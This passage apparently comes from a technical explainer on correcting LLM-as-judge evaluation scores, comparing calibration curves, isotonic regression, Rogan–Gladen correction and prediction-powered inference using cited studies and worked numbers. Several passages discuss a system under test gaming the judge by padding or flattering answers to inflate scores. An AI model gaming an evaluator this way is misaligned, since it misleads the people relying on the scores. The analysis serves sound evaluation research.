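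The shape of the correction mattered more when the evaluator needed probabilities. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* measured log loss, which is lower for better predictions and heavily penalises confident mistakes, on the answer pairs of RewardBench. Beta calibration with a penalty on its parameters scored 0.006, and Platt scaling scored 0.022. Without the penalty, beta calibration memorised its labels just as isotonic regression did, so having few parameters was not enough to prevent memorisation. A single mistake at a predicted probability of exactly 0 or 1 makes the log loss infinite, so *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) keeps isotonic predictions at least one millionth away from both values.

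Even fitting a line requires a reasonable number of labels. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted lines to repeated random samples of human-rated items, and the 95% interval for the result included zero when samples had fewer than about 40 items. An evaluator with 20 labels can estimate a constant offset but will probably not learn much about the curve.

Smooth curves are no better than isotonic regression at removing exploitable score error. In the earlier padding example, the true curve was a straight line, and it kept 0.08 of the 0.10 that padding added to each score. Smooth curves do reduce what a system can gain by inflating only the responses just below a step, because they have no steps.

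### Correcting a yes-or-no judge

Some judges only accept or reject a response. Two numbers describe the errors of such a judge. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of good responses that it accepts, and specificity, Sp, is the share of bad responses that it rejects. If a share θ of a system's responses is good, the judge accepts a share

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

The left-hand term counts good responses that the judge rightly accepts, and the other counts bad ones that it wrongly accepts. Solving for θ gives

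θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for error in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. For example, if a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7 and accepts half of a system's responses, the corrected share of good responses is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.40.

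The denominator is Youden's J, which measures how well the judge separates good responses from bad ones. Here J is 0.5, so an error of 0.02 in the acceptance rate becomes an error of 0.04 in the corrected estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small.

The correction is also unstable when either error rate is estimated from a handful of labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, only three labels were available to estimate specificity, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labels for each of two conditions. The correction changed the difference between them from 0.113 to 0.032. The interval around the corrected difference,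 −0.146 to 0.197, was too wide to tell which condition was higher.

If the labels come from the system under test, averaging them is often better. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected estimate beats the average of the same number of labels. If half the responses are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time, even with unlimited judge scores. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, where model responses are easier to compare, GPT-4.1 mini met the condition.

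### Why the mix of labels matters

Landesberg and Narayan compared Rogan–Gladen correction with their own calibration on 9,999 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. The gold label was the voter's choice, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. Since Rogan–Gladen needs a yes-or-no verdict, they cut the judge's score at a threshold and tried five thresholds. These are the results with the best one:

| | Calibration | Rogan–Gladen |
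|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 0.004 | 0.061 |
| Half-width of the 95% interval | 0.015 | 0.136 |
| Coverage of the interval | 96.4% | 98.9% |

They give two reasons for the gap. Dividing by J, which averaged 0.41, magnifies errors, and the threshold discards information in the score. Both reasons are sound, but the effects don't seem large enough to explain a fifteenfold difference. With a balanced test, equal accuracy on both labels, and many judge scores, the variance formulas imply that the Rogan–Gladen error is 1/J, or about 2.4, times the error of residual-corrected calibration based on the same verdicts. Using the full score would widen the gap somewhat.

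The error of 0.004 is also smaller than the sampling error in the average of 9,999 yes-or-no labels, which is 0.005, so it presumably measures distance from the average over those same pairs or leaves out part of the sampling noise. In a second experiment under ordinary conditions, the errors were 0.009 and 0.032. Their ratio, about 3.6, is a more believable estimate of calibration's advantage.

The second experiment also varied the mix of labels. The voters chose the first response in about 51% of the test pairs. When Landesberg and Narayan built a labelled sample in which this share was 30%, the calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low, and when the share was 70%, it was 0.14 too high. The average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.007 throughout.

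Bayes' rule explains the difference. If a share π of the labelled sample is good, the chance that an accepted response is good is

Se × π / (Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π))

This chance depends on π even if the judge's error rates never change. Here are the results for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, applied to a target system whose responses are half good:

| | Labelled sample 50% good | Labelled sample 30% good |
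|---|---|---|
| Calibrated value of an acceptance | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Calibrated value of a rejection | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Calibrated average for the target | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate for the target | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the judge's error rates stay fixed, the bias in the calibrated average equals the difference in mix multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between calibrated score and label in the labelled sample. The bias is therefore zero for a perfect judge (ρ = 1), while a useless judge (ρ = 0) leaves the estimate equal to the labelled sample's average. In the Arena experiment, a sample whose average was 0.21 too low produced an estimate that was 0.14 too low, so the judge's scores removed only a third of the difference.

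This matters whenever a new system is much better or worse than the base system, even if the evaluator chose the labeled examples at random. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on both systems, the calibration curve understates the change in quality, but Rogan–Gladen does not. The earlier example, in which noise in the judge's scores reduced the measured improvement by a fifth, shows the same effect.

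Rogan–Gladen also gives the evaluator more freedom in choosing which responses to label, because it estimates the error rates for good and bad responses separately. An evaluator can use an existing test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind will shorten the interval most.

But choosing which responses to label by judge score has the opposite effect. Suppose the evaluator labels accepted responses at five times the rate of rejected ones. The share of good responses among accepted responses is unchanged, so the calibrated average is still 0.50, while the apparent sensitivity rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and the apparent specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.32. Without weights to undo the selection, Rogan–Gladen gives −0.49, which is impossible for a share.

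Neither method can correct for a system that exploits the judge. Suppose 40% of a system's responses are good, and padding raises the share of bad responses that the judge accepts from 0.3 to 0.4. The acceptance rate rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The Rogan–Gladen estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.52, while a calibration curve fitted to the unpadded responses raises its estimate only to 0.43. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, which lets it recover a real improvement in full but here also doubles the false increase.

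### Correcting the average when the curve is wrong

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, corrects the average without fitting a curve at all. With the judge score and the gold label on the same scale, the estimate is

average of S over all responses + average of (Y − S) over the labelled responses

This is the residual-corrected estimate that Causal Judge Evaluation uses, with the raw score in place of the calibrated one. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the score by a weight that minimises the estimate's variance. If the judge is uninformative, the weight shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the plain average of the labels.

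*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these estimates differ only in the curve they use. The most precise one uses the true calibration curve, E[Y | S]. A poor curve widens the interval but does not bias the estimate, as long as the labelled responses are a random sample of the responses whose average the evaluator wants to estimate. This holds even if the system pads its answers and the evaluator never measures the padding.

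The correction works with any curve, but isotonic regression can make the estimate more precise only if the judge is informative and the true curve bends. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a judge sorted items into three categories with scores of 1, 2 and 3. The average labels were 1 and 2 for the lower categories and anywhere from 3 to 9 for the top one. All the corrected intervals kept roughly the intended coverage. They were widest with raw scores, narrower with a straight line, and narrowest with a spline or a separate average for each category.

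If the top category averages 9 and 10% of 2,000 items have labels, the variance formula gives a standard error of 0.143 with a straight line and 0.107 with the true curve. Chen and colleagues did not test isotonic regression, but with this many labels it would almost always give the same result as separate averages, because the category averages rise.

With a yes-or-no judge, isotonic regression has no such advantage. The curve has only two points, so a straight line fits it exactly. For this case, Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise in large samples as using the true curve. They also prove that ordinary prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. These results assume that the labels come from the same population as the test, so they don't contradict Rogan–Gladen's advantage when the mix changes.

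Their test on real votes shows how little a weak judge contributes. They used three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, with 414 to 494 votes each, and treated a random tenth of the votes as labelled. The judges were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, and J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. These are the average widths of the 90% intervals over 1,000 random splits. The last row is a rough calculation of the width from the labelled votes alone:

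| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ or a fitted curve | 0.27–0.30 |
| Labelled votes alone | 0.23–0.26 |

Even the best methods did no better than ignoring the judge. Ordinary prediction-powered inference can do much worse because it subtracts noisy verdicts at full weight. On one pairing, GPT-5.2 had a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.50. If the votes were evenly split, its verdicts would differ from the voters' 43% of the time, and the differences Y − S would have a variance of about 0.42, compared with 0.25 for the votes.

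A tuned weight on the raw scores helped just as little with the workplace ratings that Lyu and Thompson studied, changing the standard error by −4% to +2%.

The main reason to fit a calibration curve is to use it where labels are missing, whereas PPI++ needs labels for each system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that evaluators can also reuse Rogan–Gladen error rates across systems if the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. Reusing a calibration curve requires mean transport instead of equal error rates.

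### Giving the correction more information

All these methods start from a single score or verdict, so none can distinguish between two responses that receive the same one. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo and colleagues also use the judge's written explanation. They convert the explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fit a regression that predicts human ratings from those numbers and the original score. If a judge praises one answer's warm tone and another's correct reasoning, the regression can predict different human ratings for the two answers even when both score 8.

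This could catch some flattery or padding that a length covariate would miss, but only if the judge's explanations mention it and the labelled sample contains enough examples. A numerical summary of a text often has hundreds or thousands of entries, so with 50 labels the regression would need a strong penalty to avoid overfitting. A system could also still learn to produce answers that elicit the kinds of explanation the regression scores highly.

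Another option is to use the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible mark. When Subasic and colleagues did this with their quantile-matching method, the corrected scores matched the distribution of human scores slightly better, but the median error per response stayed at 0.53 and the calculation took about 50 times as long.

Scores from several judges or rubrics also add information, but calibrating them together requires more labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats panel design as a problem of dividing a limited number of labels. Three judges that each score from 1 to 5 can produce 125 combinations of scores. With 50 labels, most combinations would have none, so the evaluator would have to average the three scores or assume that their effects are additive.

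The evaluator can also put the labels into the judge's prompt as worked examples. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found this more reliable than rescaling the scores when few items were rated. Unlike a rising calibration curve, worked examples can change the order in which the judge ranks responses. But they also change how the judge scores, so the evaluator needs further labels to calibrate and audit the judge with its new prompt.

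### Which method fits which situation

The label counts below are rough guides because they depend on how noisy the labels are and how closely the judge's scores follow them.

| Situation | Suitable method | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels from each system, informative judge | PPI++ or a residual-corrected curve | The labels are a random sample of the system's responses |
| Random labels from each system, weak judge | Average of the gold labels | The labels are a random sample of the system's responses |
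| About 40 to 100 labels from the base system only | Straight line or logistic curve | Mean transport and roughly the right shape |
| Several hundred labels from the base system only, curved relation | Isotonic regression | Mean transport and a rising curve |
| Yes-or-no judge, labelled sample with a different share of good responses | Rogan–Gladen | Stable error rates, J well above zero and enough labels of both kinds |
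| Labels chosen by judge score | Calibration curve | The same average label at each score in the target system |
| Bias that follows a measured feature such as length | Two-stage calibration | Labelled responses that vary in that feature, and the same effect in the target system |
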